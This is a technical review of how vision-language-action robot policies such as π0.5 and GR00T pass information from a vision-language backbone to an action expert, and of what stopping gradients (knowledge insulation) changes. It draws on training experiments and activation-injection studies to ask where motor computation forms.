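# Where motor representations form in robot policies when gradients into the vision-language backbone are stopped

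## How an action expert reads a vision-language backbone

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction as input and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model, which has already learned from web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. Many current designs keep that pretrained network as a *backbone* and attach a smaller network, the *action expert*, which produces the movements. When someone tells the robot to pick up a cup, the backbone processes the image and the instruction, and the expert outputs joint positions. The question is which part of the network works out the path that this particular arm should take to the cup.

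*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes a household robot whose model sends target positions 50 times a second to simple feedback controllers, with no separate trajectory planner or collision checker, so the robot's movements must be planned inside the model. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.5, compares the image encoder to a visual cortex, the language model to a prefrontal cortex and the action expert to a motor cortex in *VLAs that Train Fast, Run Fast, and Generalize Better* (2025). On that analogy, the expert plans the movement. But the company also writes in the article that its training equips the backbone with "representations for motor control". Both statements can be true, because a network may hold information about a coming movement without calculating the movement. Distinguishing the two requires examining what the backbone passes to the expert.

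### One control step in π0.5

The backbone of π0.5 is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model with about 3 billion parameters. According to *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), the image encoder has 400 million of these and the language model has 2.6 billion. The action expert has about 300 million parameters. The language model and the expert are both transformers with 18 layers. A transformer keeps one vector for each *token* (a fragment of text, a patch of an image or, in the expert, one future robot action), and every layer adds to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*, which is 2,048 numbers wide in the backbone and 1,024 in the expert.

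Given a household command such as "clear the table", the model first generates a shorter text instruction, or subtask, such as "pick up the cup". The movement depends on this subtask rather than the original command. The backbone receives the subtask, images from the two wrist cameras and the forward camera, and the robot's joint positions as tokens. In each layer, attention moves information between these tokens. The layer computes a *query*, a *key* and a *value* for each token, compares each query with all the keys, and gives each token an average of the values, weighted by how well their keys match its query. The model stores the backbone's keys and values from every layer in a *key-value cache*, and the backbone does not run again for this movement.

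The expert starts from 50 tokens of random noise, one for each action in the *action chunk*, the short sequence of future actions that the model predicts at once. At 50 actions a second the chunk covers one second of movement. At a given layer, let $X_b$ stand for the backbone's vectors and $X_a$ for the expert's. The backbone's weights turn $X_b$ into keys $K_b$ and values $V_b$, and the expert's own weights turn $X_a$ into $Q_a$, $K_a$ and $V_a$. The action tokens then receive

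$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_a\,[K_b;\,K_a]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_b;\,V_a] \;=\; P_{ab}V_b + P_{aa}V_a$$

where the semicolon stacks one set of keys or values on top of the other and $d$ is the length of a key, 256 in both networks. That shared length is what allows a network of width 1,024 to attend to one of width 2,048. $P_{ab}$ holds the attention weights from action tokens to the backbone and $P_{aa}$ those among the action tokens. For each action token the two sets of weights add up to one, so more attention to the scene means less to the rest of the movement. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, split the layer in this way because their training method, knowledge insulation, blocks the expert's training signal at $K_b$ and $V_b$.

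PaliGemma computes a single set of keys and values per layer, which all its attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) share. The action expert therefore receives only 512 numbers per backbone token at each layer, while the residual stream holds 2,048. Over 18 layers, though, the expert receives 9,216 numbers per token.

Each expert layer also attends to the backbone layer at the same depth. Layer 5 of the expert uses keys and values from layer 5 of the backbone and no other backbone layer, so it can draw only on what the backbone has computed by that depth and what earlier expert layers have gathered. Because a layer computes its keys and values from the vectors that enter it, whatever the backbone's eighteenth and last layer adds to the stream never reaches the expert and is used only for text prediction.

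Action tokens attend to the backbone's tokens and to each other, but no backbone token attends to an action token, so running the backbone again would give the same keys and values as the cache. Reusing the cache saves a lot of time. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports timings on a consumer graphics card for the predecessor model, which has the same dimensions. Encoding three camera images took 14 milliseconds, the single pass over the observation took 32, and all ten passes over the action tokens took 27 in total. The documentation of SGLang, a system for serving models, describes the same arrangement for its version of π0.5, which encodes the images and text once and then runs only the expert in a loop.

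### From noise to a movement

The loop is there because of *flow matching*, the method that trains the expert. Take a recorded action chunk $x_1$ and a chunk of pure noise $x_0$, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

The straight line from noise to movement has the constant direction $x_1 - x_0$. Given the mixture $x_t$, the mixing level $t$ and the backbone's keys and values for the observation $o$, the expert learns to predict that direction, $v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$, under a squared-error loss. At run time there is no recorded chunk. The model draws fresh noise and follows the predictions in small steps:

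$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$$

Both π0 and π0.5 use ten steps, so $\delta = 0.1$. (The signs here follow Wulff and Cangelosi. The two π papers print the training target the other way round, as noise minus action, which does not fit the update rule in the π0 paper.)

One step is not enough because a squared-error loss trains the expert to predict an average. At $t = 0$ the input is pure noise and contains no information about the movement, so the best prediction is the average of all the movements demonstrated in similar scenes, minus the noise. If half the demonstrations pass to the left of a bottle and half to the right, that average goes through the bottle. The prediction can settle on a path that a demonstrator might have taken only in later steps, when the mixture of noise and movement already leans to one side.

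For π0, Black and colleagues hypothesize that predicting the average action is the hard part, because a camera view and an instruction constrain the right movement much more than a caption constrains an image, and that movement is hard to find. They therefore trained the expert more often on very noisy mixtures. Their hypothesis bears directly on the cup example. The choice between left and right depends on the noise, which enters only the expert, so the expert must make that choice. The average path depends only on the observation, so either network could compute it, or each could compute part of it.

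The expert can also do more sequential computation than its size suggests. Its ten passes through 18 layers amount to 180 layers in sequence, compared with 18 for the backbone. Only the half-finished action chunk carries over from one pass to the next, and the expert recomputes its internal vectors each time.

### Separate cross-attention in GR00T

Kadam and Parsa, in the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), call flow-matching experts the current default in frontier systems, and the π0 layout remains in use with newer backbones. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), for example, attach a π0-style expert to a 4-billion-parameter backbone and pass it the key-value cache in the same manner. The main alternative comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025), a model for humanoid robots, the action module also learns by flow matching, but its layers alternate between two kinds.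 In a self-attention layer, the action and state tokens attend only to each other. In a cross-attention layer they attend only to the backbone's output $\phi$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_a K_\phi^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V_\phi$$

GR00T's architecture fixes the backbone's share of attention at 100% in each cross-attention layer. In a π layer, nearly all the attention can go to the action tokens instead, so researchers can measure the backbone's share in π0.5. The π models also compute the backbone's keys and values with the backbone's own weights, whereas GR00T's action module computes them from $\phi$ with its own weights.

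GR00T N1 also takes backbone features from a single layer. Its designers chose the twelfth because they found that a middle layer gave faster inference and a higher success rate than the last one. Every cross-attention layer in the action module uses that same output. Kadam and Parsa classify π0 as one network because its action expert attends to the backbone at every layer, and GR00T as two because a single representation passes from the backbone to the action module.

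The later GR00T N1.7 (NVIDIA, 2026), released in April, pairs a 2-billion-parameter backbone with a 32-layer action module. Wulff and Cangelosi note that, by default, only every fourth layer of that module attends to the instruction tokens. Jetson AI Lab's deployment guide, *Isaac GR00T N1.7 on Jetson Thor*, lists the cross-attention keys and values as a component separate from the 32 layers, much like the cache in the π models. It also lists four self-attention layers over the vision-language tokens as a separate component, so it takes some care to say where the backbone ends and the action module begins.

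### Where the robot's own position enters

Joint sensors give the arm's position exactly, while a camera shows it only roughly. Models differ in which network receives the sensor reading. In π0, the action expert receives the joint angles as a separate token next to the noisy actions. The attention mask keeps the backbone's tokens from attending to this token because PaliGemma's original training did not include such inputs. The backbone therefore receives the arm's position only through camera images, and the expert must compute any part of the movement that depends on the exact joint angles, such as how far the elbow still has to turn.

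In π0.5, the joint positions go into the backbone. Black and colleagues round them to discrete values and enter them as text alongside the instruction. Driess and colleagues also tried using a special token for each value and projecting the raw values directly into the backbone. The π0.5 expert gets all its information about the current situation through the backbone's keys and values, and its only other inputs are noise and the step counter. The backbone receives the scene, the instruction and the arm's position, which are all that the average path depends on. So π0.5's architecture doesn't determine where most of the calculation happens, whereas π0's requires the expert to do some of it.

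| | π0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone parameters | about 3 billion | about 3 billion | 1.34 billion | about 2 billion |
| What the action module reads | keys and values of all 18 layers | keys and values of all 18 layers | output of layer 12 | output of a 16-layer language model |
| Robot state enters through | the expert | the backbone, as text | the action module | the action module |
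| Denoising steps | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4 |

### Information, computation and use

The architecture of π0.5 does not settle where motor representations form, so researchers have to look at what the trained networks contain, and they need to distinguish motor information from motor computation. *Motor information* means facts about the coming movement that someone can decode from a model's internal states. For example, the backbone holds motor information if a simple formula, applied to its vectors for the cup, predicts across many scenes how far to the left the gripper will move. *Motor computation* is the processing that turns scene, instruction and robot state into a specific trajectory, such as fifty sets of joint targets that move the gripper round the bottle and down over the cup.

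*Causal use* is the further claim that the policy's output depends on the information. To test this, an experimenter can replace the backbone's representation of the cup's position with one from another scene. If the arm reaches for the position from that scene, the policy was using the representation. If the arm moves as before, the representation didn't affect the movement, however easy it was to decode.

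The raw pixels already determine where the cup is, and a powerful enough decoder could work out the direction of the reach from them without the backbone. Decoding that direction from a layer with such a decoder therefore shows little about what the backbone has computed, so researchers prefer a *linear probe*, a linear model trained to predict a quantity, such as the gripper's next displacement, from the vectors at one layer. Because the probe is so weak, it succeeds only if the layer holds the quantity in a fairly explicit form, but its success is not evidence that later layers use that quantity.

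A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that represents each internal vector as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the moments when a feature is active and try to name it, for example "gripper about to close". They don't have to decide in advance which quantity to look for, but the names are their interpretations.

Testing whether a model's output causally depends on a layer requires intervening on that layer. In *activation patching*, a researcher runs the model on a clean input and a corrupted one, such as an instruction with "left" changed to "right", then repeats the corrupted run with the internal state at one layer replaced by the state from the clean run. Wulff and Cangelosi score each run's output with a single number and define a layer's effect as the patched run's score minus the corrupted run's. A large difference means that the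 layer carries information the output depends on. Their score is the flow-matching error on recorded frames, so it measures effects on the predicted movement, not on whether a robot finishes the task. Activation patching requires a separate run for every layer and position. *Attribution patching* estimates the same effects from gradients, using two forward passes and one backward pass in total, but it can over- or understate them.

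*Attention knockout* blocks attention between chosen tokens instead of replacing a hidden state. For example, a researcher stops the action tokens from attending to the image tokens and records what fails. If all attention to the backbone is blocked, π0 keeps its joint angles but π0.5 loses them, so π0.5 might fail because it lacks the arm's position rather than the cup's. Blocking only the image tokens may remove too little, because the backbone's tokens attend to one another. By the middle layers, the tokens for "pick up the cup" may already carry the cup's location, and the action tokens can still attend to them.

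## What stopping the gradient changes and what it leaves unchanged

Knowledge insulation is a method of training robot policies in which the action expert adapts to the backbone without the expert's errors changing the backbone's weights. Driess and colleagues developed it to fix a fault in π0. When someone told a π0 robot to clear away a spoon, it picked up a piece of trash instead, although its backbone came from a model that had learned from the web what a spoon is. Driess and colleagues attribute the fault to the action expert, whose weights are random when training begins. In π0, the expert's errors change the backbone's weights as well as its own, and the early changes presumably damage what the backbone had already learned.

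The damage reaches the backbone through the *gradient*, which gives, for each weight in a network, the rate at which the error changes as that weight increases. Training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. The expert's output depends on its own weights and, through the keys and values it receives, on the backbone's weights, so ordinary training adjusts both. Knowledge insulation still gives the expert the keys and values but cancels the adjustment to the backbone.

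### Two losses and a stop

The backbone then needs some other training signal about movement. Driess and colleagues have it predict the same action chunk as a string of discrete tokens. A tokenizer called FAST produces them: it applies a discrete cosine transform to each joint's curve, which rewrites the curve as a sum of slow and fast waves, then rounds the size of each wave and merges common combinations into single tokens. The backbone learns to predict these tokens one at a time, as it would predict words. The same training run also includes image captions, questions about pictures, object locations and plans for robot tasks. Meanwhile the expert learns the continuous version of the chunk by flow matching. The total loss is

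$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{token}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{token}}$ is the cross-entropy (the negative logarithm of the probability that the backbone assigns to each correct token) and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}}$ is the expert's flow-matching error.

The stop is a small change to the attention layer. Where action tokens attend to the backbone, the layer wraps the backbone's keys and values in an operator $\mathrm{sg}$:

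$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_a\,[\mathrm{sg}(K_b);\,K_a]^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[\mathrm{sg}(V_b);\,V_a]$$

In the forward pass, $\mathrm{sg}(x)$ equals $x$, but the software treats it as a constant when computing gradients. Attention among the backbone's own tokens does not use this operator, so the token loss trains the backbone normally. Each loss acts on its own set of weights, which is why Driess and colleagues can set $\alpha$ to 1 instead of tuning the balance between the losses.

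Policies with a separate cross-attention module need the stop in a different place. *LabVLA* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for laboratory work and puts the stop on the backbone's hidden states. A learned projection, which the flow loss still trains, then passes these states to the expert. In the π layout, the weights that produce $K_b$ and $V_b$ belong to the backbone, so the flow loss cannot change them. It can only train the expert to form better queries and make better use of what it receives. LabVLA's expert therefore has more freedom to select from the backbone's states, although both designs count as knowledge insulation.

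### Why no gradient gets through

Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026), in *FineART*, present a dataset of two-armed robot demonstrations and a policy built on π0.5, and their appendix works through the gradients layer by layer. Let $\theta_b$ be any weight in the backbone and $A^{(l)}$ the attention output for the action tokens at layer $l$. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial A^{(l)}}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{\partial A^{(l)}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^{(l)})}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b^{(l)})}{\partial \theta_b} + \frac{\partial A^{(l)}}{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b^{(l)})}\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b^{(l)})}{\partial \theta_b} = 0$$

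because the second factor in each product is zero by definition.

The expert's queries at layer 5 also depend indirectly on the backbone, because layers 1 to 4 have already mixed backbone values into the action tokens. But those values also passed through a stop, and the action tokens at layer 1 contain only noise and the step counter, so no gradient reaches the backbone through the queries at any layer. Since the flow loss depends only on the expert's outputs, its gradient is zero for every backbone weight, including those in the image encoder and the word embeddings. This requires a stop at every layer. If the stop were missing at layer 10 alone, the gradient of the flow loss would reach the weights that produce that layer's keys and values, and through them every backbone layer below.

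The token losses never pass through a stop, so their gradients reach the backbone in full.

Stopping the gradient does not change the function computed in the forward pass. Given the same weights and noise, an insulated network and an ordinary one produce the same movement. In the trained network, everything in the backbone's key-value cache is still available to the expert. Training with the stop leads to different weights, and insulation can affect where a motor representation forms only through those weights.

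Because the expert's gradients don't reach it, an insulated backbone develops much as it would without an expert, apart from the effects of shared optimiser details such as gradient clipping. Choghari and colleagues' software can therefore skip the backward pass through the backbone when a batch has only the flow loss. Any motor information in such a backbone must come from its original pretraining or from the token losses.

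### An example with two weights

Suppose the backbone has a single weight $w$ and turns an input $x$ into a value $v = w x$. The expert also has a single weight, $u$, and outputs $y = u v$. Let $x = 2$, $w = 0.5$ and $u = 1$, so that $v = 1$ and $y = 1$. If the correct output is 3, the squared error is $(1-3)^2 = 4$, and the gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = 2(y-3)\,v = -4, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = 2(y-3)\,u\,x = -8$$

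Both gradients are negative, so ordinary training raises both weights. With a stop-gradient on $v$, the gradient for $w$ becomes 0 while the gradient for $u$ is still −4. Training then adjusts only the expert's weight, $u$, which rises to 3.

If $w$ instead starts at 0, the backbone's value is $v = 0$, the output is 0 whatever $u$ is, and the gradient for $u$ is $2(0-3)\cdot 0 = 0$. Ordinary training would still make progress, because $w$ would receive a gradient of −12 and begin to grow. With the stop, neither weight changes. An expert cannot learn from a backbone that provides no useful features, which is why Driess and colleagues call the stop sensible "if and only if" the backbone also learns to predict actions.

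We can give the backbone its own action loss, $(v-3)^2$, as a stand-in for the discrete tokens. At $w = 0.5$ this loss supplies a gradient of $2(1-3)\cdot 2 = -8$, which happens to equal the gradient that the stop removed. Training now ends with $w = 1.5$, $v = 3$ and $u = 1$, so the backbone computes the answer and the expert passes it on unchanged.

In the version without the backbone's own loss, the expert tripled a value that was too small. Both versions block the same gradient and end with the right output, but the computation happens in different places, so the stop-gradient doesn't determine the location. The location depends heavily on what the backbone's own loss requires it to compute, and in a real policy that loss applies to tokens the expert never receives.

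### The tokens hidden from the expert

During training, the model's input begins with the images, the text and the robot's state, which form the *prefix*. The FAST tokens and the noisy continuous action tokens follow. Both groups attend to the prefix. Each FAST token also attends to earlier FAST tokens, and the continuous action tokens attend to each other. An attention mask prevents either group from attending to the other.

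The mask hides the FAST tokens from the expert because they encode the movement it has to predict. In training, the model receives the correct tokens as input while it learns to predict the next one, so an expert with access to them could decode the answer and ignore the scene. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes the same precaution in a driving model by ending the expert's cache at the marker that introduces a trajectory. A leak in the other direction also seems to do harm. In a comparison by Driess and colleagues, HybridVLA, an earlier design that lets discrete tokens attend to continuous ones, did significantly worse than their method at putting objects in a drawer.

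The expert never uses the FAST tokens, so Physical Intelligence discards them after training. The policy is fast because the robot doesn't have to generate them. π0-FAST, a version of π0 with no action expert, generates its tokens one at a time and takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement, whereas the timed stages of π0 add up to 73 milliseconds.

The mask also affects where motor representations need to form. During training, the same backbone weights run at both the prefix and FAST positions. To predict the tenth FAST token, for example, the layers at the ninth position compute the next piece of the movement from the prefix and the first nine tokens. The prefix has to hold the information needed for this computation in a usable form, but it doesn't have to hold the result. Only the first FAST token is predicted at the last prefix position, and the last backbone layer,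 whose output the expert never receives, can do part of that prediction.

The FAST positions are absent at deployment, so if the backbone did most of its motor computation there, the expert has to do equivalent work itself from the same inputs. A backbone can therefore be capable of producing a movement but not produce one when the robot runs. Driess and colleagues argue that the token loss ensures the backbone's activations "contain enough information to infer the actions". This claim about motor information leaves open how much of the inference happens before the expert takes over.

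### What changed in the robots' behaviour

Driess and colleagues compared the insulated policy with several alternatives. *Joint training* uses both losses without stopping the gradient, so the expert's gradient also changes the backbone. The *frozen* version keeps the pretrained backbone fixed and trains only the expert. The original π0 recipe uses only the flow loss and only robot data. They tested each policy ten times on each real-world task.

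In the drawer task, a single arm in an unfamiliar kitchen had to open a drawer, put three objects in it and close it again, for a maximum of five points. The insulated policy scored highest. Joint training often failed to follow the instruction, and so did π0, while π0-FAST understood the instruction but moved slowly and often could not open the drawer. In the shirt-folding task, with two arms, the insulated policy again came first. Frozen backbones scored 0%. Physical Intelligence gives the p-value for the difference between the insulated policy and each alternative:

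| Insulated policy compared with | Shirt folding | Items in drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.083 | 0.049 |
| π0-FAST | 0.782 | 0.030 |
| π0 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| Frozen backbone | 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The evidence against freezing is much stronger than the evidence against joint training. Only the first row isolates the effect of the stop-gradient, and its two p-values fall just below and just above the usual 5% significance threshold.

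Training on web data can give the backbone much of the protection that stopping the gradient provides. In one test, a robot cleared a table by sorting twelve objects into a bin for dishes and one for trash. Joint training and the insulated policy both did well when trained on data from one type of robot, but with data from many types, the jointly trained policy completed less of the task. Like the insulated policy, it followed instructions well when the training data included captions and questions about pictures from the web, but it did much worse without them. In tests with a mobile robot and unfamiliar objects, web data improved generalisation most, and stopping the gradient helped significantly when there was no web data.

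In the paper's best-known result, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated policy to reach a similar score on table clearing. But π0 lacks the gradient stop, the discrete tokens and the web data, so the comparison cannot show which of the three made the difference. π0-FAST, which has no action expert and so no gradient from one to stop, learned as quickly as the insulated policy. This suggests that the discrete tokens account for the speed. Predicting both kinds of action adds about 20% to training compute, but the saving in steps more than makes up for it.

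On DROID, a set of tabletop tasks for a real arm in unfamiliar surroundings, the insulated policy scored 0.55, π0 0.49 and π0-FAST 0.45, each with an uncertainty of 0.09. The ranges overlap, and the comparison included no joint-training policy. In LIBERO, a simulated manipulation benchmark, the insulated policy set records of 98.0% and 96.0% on two groups of tasks. On the group with the longest tasks, it reached 85.8%, compared with 94.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, an earlier policy that predicts a chunk of actions in parallel.

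These results all measure behaviour, so they don't show where motor representations form. Driess and colleagues counted completed steps and correctly chosen objects, but didn't decode anything from a layer or replace any internal state. A policy that picks up the right spoon might have planned the reach in its backbone or in its expert, and the score would be the same. The frozen-backbone results come closest to providing evidence about location. They show that, on these tasks, the expert could not make up for everything that a purely web-trained backbone lacks, although policies with frozen backbones do succeed on LIBERO. Driess and colleagues have released model weights, so others can examine the internal states.

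### Separating the tokens from the stop

Driess and colleagues always combined stopping the gradient with action tokens, except when they froze the backbone, so their experiments can't show how much each contributes. Hancock and colleagues varied the two independently in November 2026. They kept the language and image training in every version, and trained a driving model and two manipulation models in simulation.

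In the driving model, a 2-billion-parameter backbone feeds an expert that predicts 6.4 seconds of acceleration and steering. The researchers first compared its predictions with recorded drives. With action tokens, insulated and joint training gave nearly equal errors. Without them, joint training gave about 26% less error on ordinary scenes and 24% less on unusual ones. As the two-weight example predicts, the backbone needs a training signal about actions, and on this test it mattered little whether that signal came from the tokens or the expert.

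When the models drove in a simulator, the jointly trained one covered 70.3% of the route on average, against 60.0% for the insulated one, even with action tokens. The manipulation models also did better with joint training, with or without FAST tokens.

X Square Robot's *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar result on real robots. The company trained a 4-billion-parameter policy in several ways, each starting from a pretrained vision-language model and a new expert, and tested it on five tasks. Joint training reached 57.0% average task progress, while stopping the gradient throughout training reached 31.9%, the lowest of all the versions. Stopping the gradient at first and then allowing it partway through training reached 49.6%. Scores on questions about images were about the same across versions, with the fully stopped version marginally ahead, so protecting the backbone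 had very little benefit.

Choghari and colleagues found the opposite. They trained four policies, with and without stopping the gradient and with and without *subtask training*, in which the backbone also learns to name the next step of a long task. Stopping the gradient raised the success rate both with and without subtask training. Each score comes from 150 attempts and has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 5 points. The larger gain, 8.7 points, is suggestive, but the smaller, 3.3 points, could easily be chance.

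| Average score, % | Insulated, action tokens | Joint, action tokens | Insulated, no action tokens | Joint, no action tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hancock and colleagues, simulated driving | 60.0 | 70.3 | 42.5 | 60.1 |
| Same study, π0.5 re-implementation | 19.5 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 32.9 |
| Same study, MolmoAct2 | 22.0 | 24.3 | 14.5 | 36.5 |
| X Square Robot, five real tasks | 31.9 | 57.0 | not tested | 36.6 |
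| Choghari and colleagues, with subtask training | 28.0 | 24.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Same study, without subtask training | 26.0 | 17.3 | not tested | not tested |

The rows use different tasks and measures, so scores can only be compared within a row. Insulation without action tokens comes last in all three rows that include it, which supports Driess and colleagues' condition that the backbone must learn actions some other way. Its scores don't drop to zero as those of the frozen backbones did, perhaps because these backbones still trained on other material and the scores give credit for partial progress. The evidence for stopping the gradient is weaker, since joint training does better than insulation with action tokens in four of six rows.

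Part of the disagreement may come from what the networks had learned beforehand. Choghari and colleagues started from the released π0.5, which had already trained on a large amount of robot data, whereas Hancock and colleagues and X Square Robot attached a new expert to a backbone that had not yet learned these action tokens. Hancock and colleagues also tried training the driving backbone alone for the first third of the run. With action tokens, joint training then no longer had an advantage, as the insulated model covered 64.8% of the route and the joint one 64.6%. But they trained each version only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

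The expert's initial training also seems to matter. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *APT* that the harmful gradients come from an untrained expert learning on imbalanced data. A robot recording pairs hundreds of images with one instruction, so a new expert learns to predict movements from the images alone, and its gradients then cause the backbone to neglect language too. The team therefore first trained the expert on images and movements without instructions, keeping the backbone fixed, and added language afterwards. On LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO that moves the objects or names a different target, the policy averaged 19% success with the gradient stopped and 27% with joint training. π0.5, which they class as insulated, scored 11%, and π0 failed completely. In a separate test with unseen objects in unseen surroundings, stopping the gradient did slightly better, at 62% to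 58%. Once the expert has been trained this way, its gradients no longer appear to do much damage.

X Square Robot also measured how much each loss contributed to changes in the backbone during joint training. After the early phase, the flow loss accounted for only about 5% of the update, and nearly all the rest came from predicting action tokens and text. The exact share depends on how the company weighted its losses, but the result suggests that a jointly trained backbone learns about movement mostly from the same losses as an insulated one. Their internal features may therefore be more similar than their training methods imply, though this measurement does not compare those features directly.

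The remaining 5% may still matter. With the stop in place, the expert's flow loss fell more slowly and ended higher than in joint training, meaning the expert reproduced the recorded movements less accurately. After 70,000 training steps in X Square Robot's runs, the expert had not fully compensated for anything missing from its inputs, although in principle it could do so by doing more of the computation itself.

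## The case that motor computation moves into the action expert

The strongest argument that motor computation moves into the expert starts from what the stop-gradient does to training:

1. The flow loss changes only the expert's weights. This is a deduction, which Choghari and colleagues work through layer by layer.
2. Whatever the policy learns from the flow loss alone must therefore reside in the expert's weights. This is also a deduction.
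3. The flow loss teaches something that the discrete tokens do not, in particular fine continuous control. This is an empirical claim.
4. The π0.5 expert has no access to the scene except through attention to the backbone's keys and values. This follows from the architecture.
5. For this extra part of control, then, the expert must compute the movement itself from what it finds in the key-value cache. The conclusion is only as secure as the empirical claim about fine control.

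This computation "moves" relative to joint training, where the flow loss can train part of it into the backbone. With the gradient stop in place, the expert has to learn that part instead. The argument doesn't establish how much moves. It may not be much, since X Square Robot traced only a small share of the backbone's update to the flow loss.

Wulff and Cangelosi argue that because the expert depends on the cache, the policy's understanding of the scene is "entirely inherited" from the backbone, which makes the backbone a bottleneck for the quality of its actions. This is compatible with motor computation moving into the expert. The expert cannot recover a cup's position if the cache has lost it, but even when it receives the position, it may still have to compute the whole reach.

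### What the flow loss adds to the tokens

Suppose a tokenizer rounds a sideways reach to the nearest centimetre, and demonstrators move 12.3 cm on average. Reaches of 11.8 cm and 12.3 cm both get the token 12, but the flow loss distinguishes them because its target is the unrounded movement. An expert that learns to stop at 12.3 cm has to work out the extra 3 mm from whatever information about the cup is in the keys and values. FAST rounds the sizes of waves rather than positions, but it also discards detail finer than its rounding step.

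The tokens can carry more information than this suggests, because demonstrators vary. If their reaches have a standard deviation of half a centimetre, the correct token is 13 about 34% of the time when the average is 12.3 cm, but only 8% of the time when it is 11.8 cm. To predict these probabilities well, a backbone has to distinguish the two averages, even though both round to 12. The flow loss may therefore add less information than the size of the rounding step implies.

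The experiments give the empirical claim some support. π0-FAST, which acts through tokens alone, struggled with the kitchen drawer, but slow inference can itself make a real robot move clumsily. Speed matters less in LIBERO, whose simulator normally waits for the policy. Driess and colleagues report that on LIBERO's longest tasks, π0-FAST had a success rate of 60.2%, compared with 85.8% for the insulated policy. On the three groups of shorter tasks, the gap was only 1 to 7 points.

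On the real table-clearing task, though, π0-FAST did well but took twice as long as the insulated policy, and it folded shirts about as well. OpenVLA-OFT, which did better than either on LIBERO's longest tasks, has no flow-matching expert and trains its backbone to output continuous actions directly. A backbone can evidently learn continuous control when the gradient reaches it, but it is unclear how much of that control an insulated backbone learns from tokens.

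The expert determines in any case whether the robot passes to the left or right of the bottle, because only the expert receives the noise.

### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) conclude in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that, in policies with a separate action expert, the backbone selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. They ran more than 420,000 trials on six trained policies, nearly all in simulation, but did not compare training with and without a stopped gradient.

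Their main tool is *activation injection*, a form of activation patching that continues throughout a run. The researchers first record the policy's internal vectors at chosen layers while it performs a source task. They then start a different task, the destination task, with its own scene and instruction, and replace the vectors at the same layers with the recorded ones at each step. In π0.5 they do this at layers 16 and 17 of the expert, which are the last two of its 18 layers, counting from zero.

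To score the result, they compare the injected run's actions with those of an ordinary source run and an ordinary destination run. The cosine between two actions is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is

$$\Delta = \cos(a_{\text{inj}},\,a_{\text{src}}) - \cos(a_{\text{inj}},\,a_{\text{dst}})$$

and a positive value means that the injected run looks more like the source. Scores between −0.05 and 0.05 fall in a *tie band*, which the main *override rate* leaves out:

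$$\text{override rate} = \frac{N(\Delta > 0.05)}{N(\Delta > 0.05) + N(\Delta < -0.05)}$$

Excluding ties can raise the override rate substantially. If 60 of 100 runs follow the source, 10 follow the destination and 30 are ties, the override rate is 60/70, or 86%, although only 60% of all runs clearly followed the source.

| Model and injected network | Runs | Main override rate | Alternative measure |
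|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, expert | 1,968 | 99.6% | 99.6% with ties included |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no separate expert | 1,079 | 96.4% | 77.9% with ties included |
| SmolVLA, expert | 720 across both networks | 78.6% | no tie band |
| SmolVLA, backbone | 720 across both networks | 25.6% | no tie band |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 57.0% | 6.7% by gripper velocity, with ties included |

The π0.5 result hardly depends on the tie band, because only 0.3% of its cases are ties. The result for GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of N1.7, changes greatly when the researchers compare the gripper's velocity instead of the commanded actions. Its commands resembled the source's a little more often than not, but its gripper rarely moved as the source's had. Ties do not explain the drop, since they make up only 5.6% of the velocity cases.

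A high override rate also doesn't mean that the robot completes the source task. Under injection, π0.5 completed the destination task only 2.6% of the time. It reached towards where the source task's objects would have been, but any objects it moved belonged to the destination task.

The cosine compares directions one step at a time, so Grant and colleagues also compared the shapes of whole paths, using a method that stretches time to align them. By this measure, 87.0% of 338 π0.5 runs were closer to the source. On the longest tasks, 45.8% of 24 runs were closer, which they attribute to injection cutting many of those runs short. When they replayed the recorded steps in random order, the override rate fell only from 100% to 87% on one version of π0.5, and it fell to about 70% on three others. Much of the override rate therefore reflects the general direction of the source movement rather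 than its exact sequence.

### Comparing the expert with the backbone

The SmolVLA results are more useful than the π0.5 override rate for locating motor computation because they compare the backbone and the expert directly, while the π0.5 rate describes only the expert. SmolVLA is a 450-million-parameter policy whose backbone and expert have 32 layers each. Its expert alternates between cross-attention and self-attention layers, as GR00T's action module does. Injection into the expert produced about three times as many overrides as injection into the backbone. After expert injection the arm reached for the wrong place, whereas after backbone injection it tended to stall until time ran out. This pattern would result if the backbone selected the goal and the expert computed the movement.

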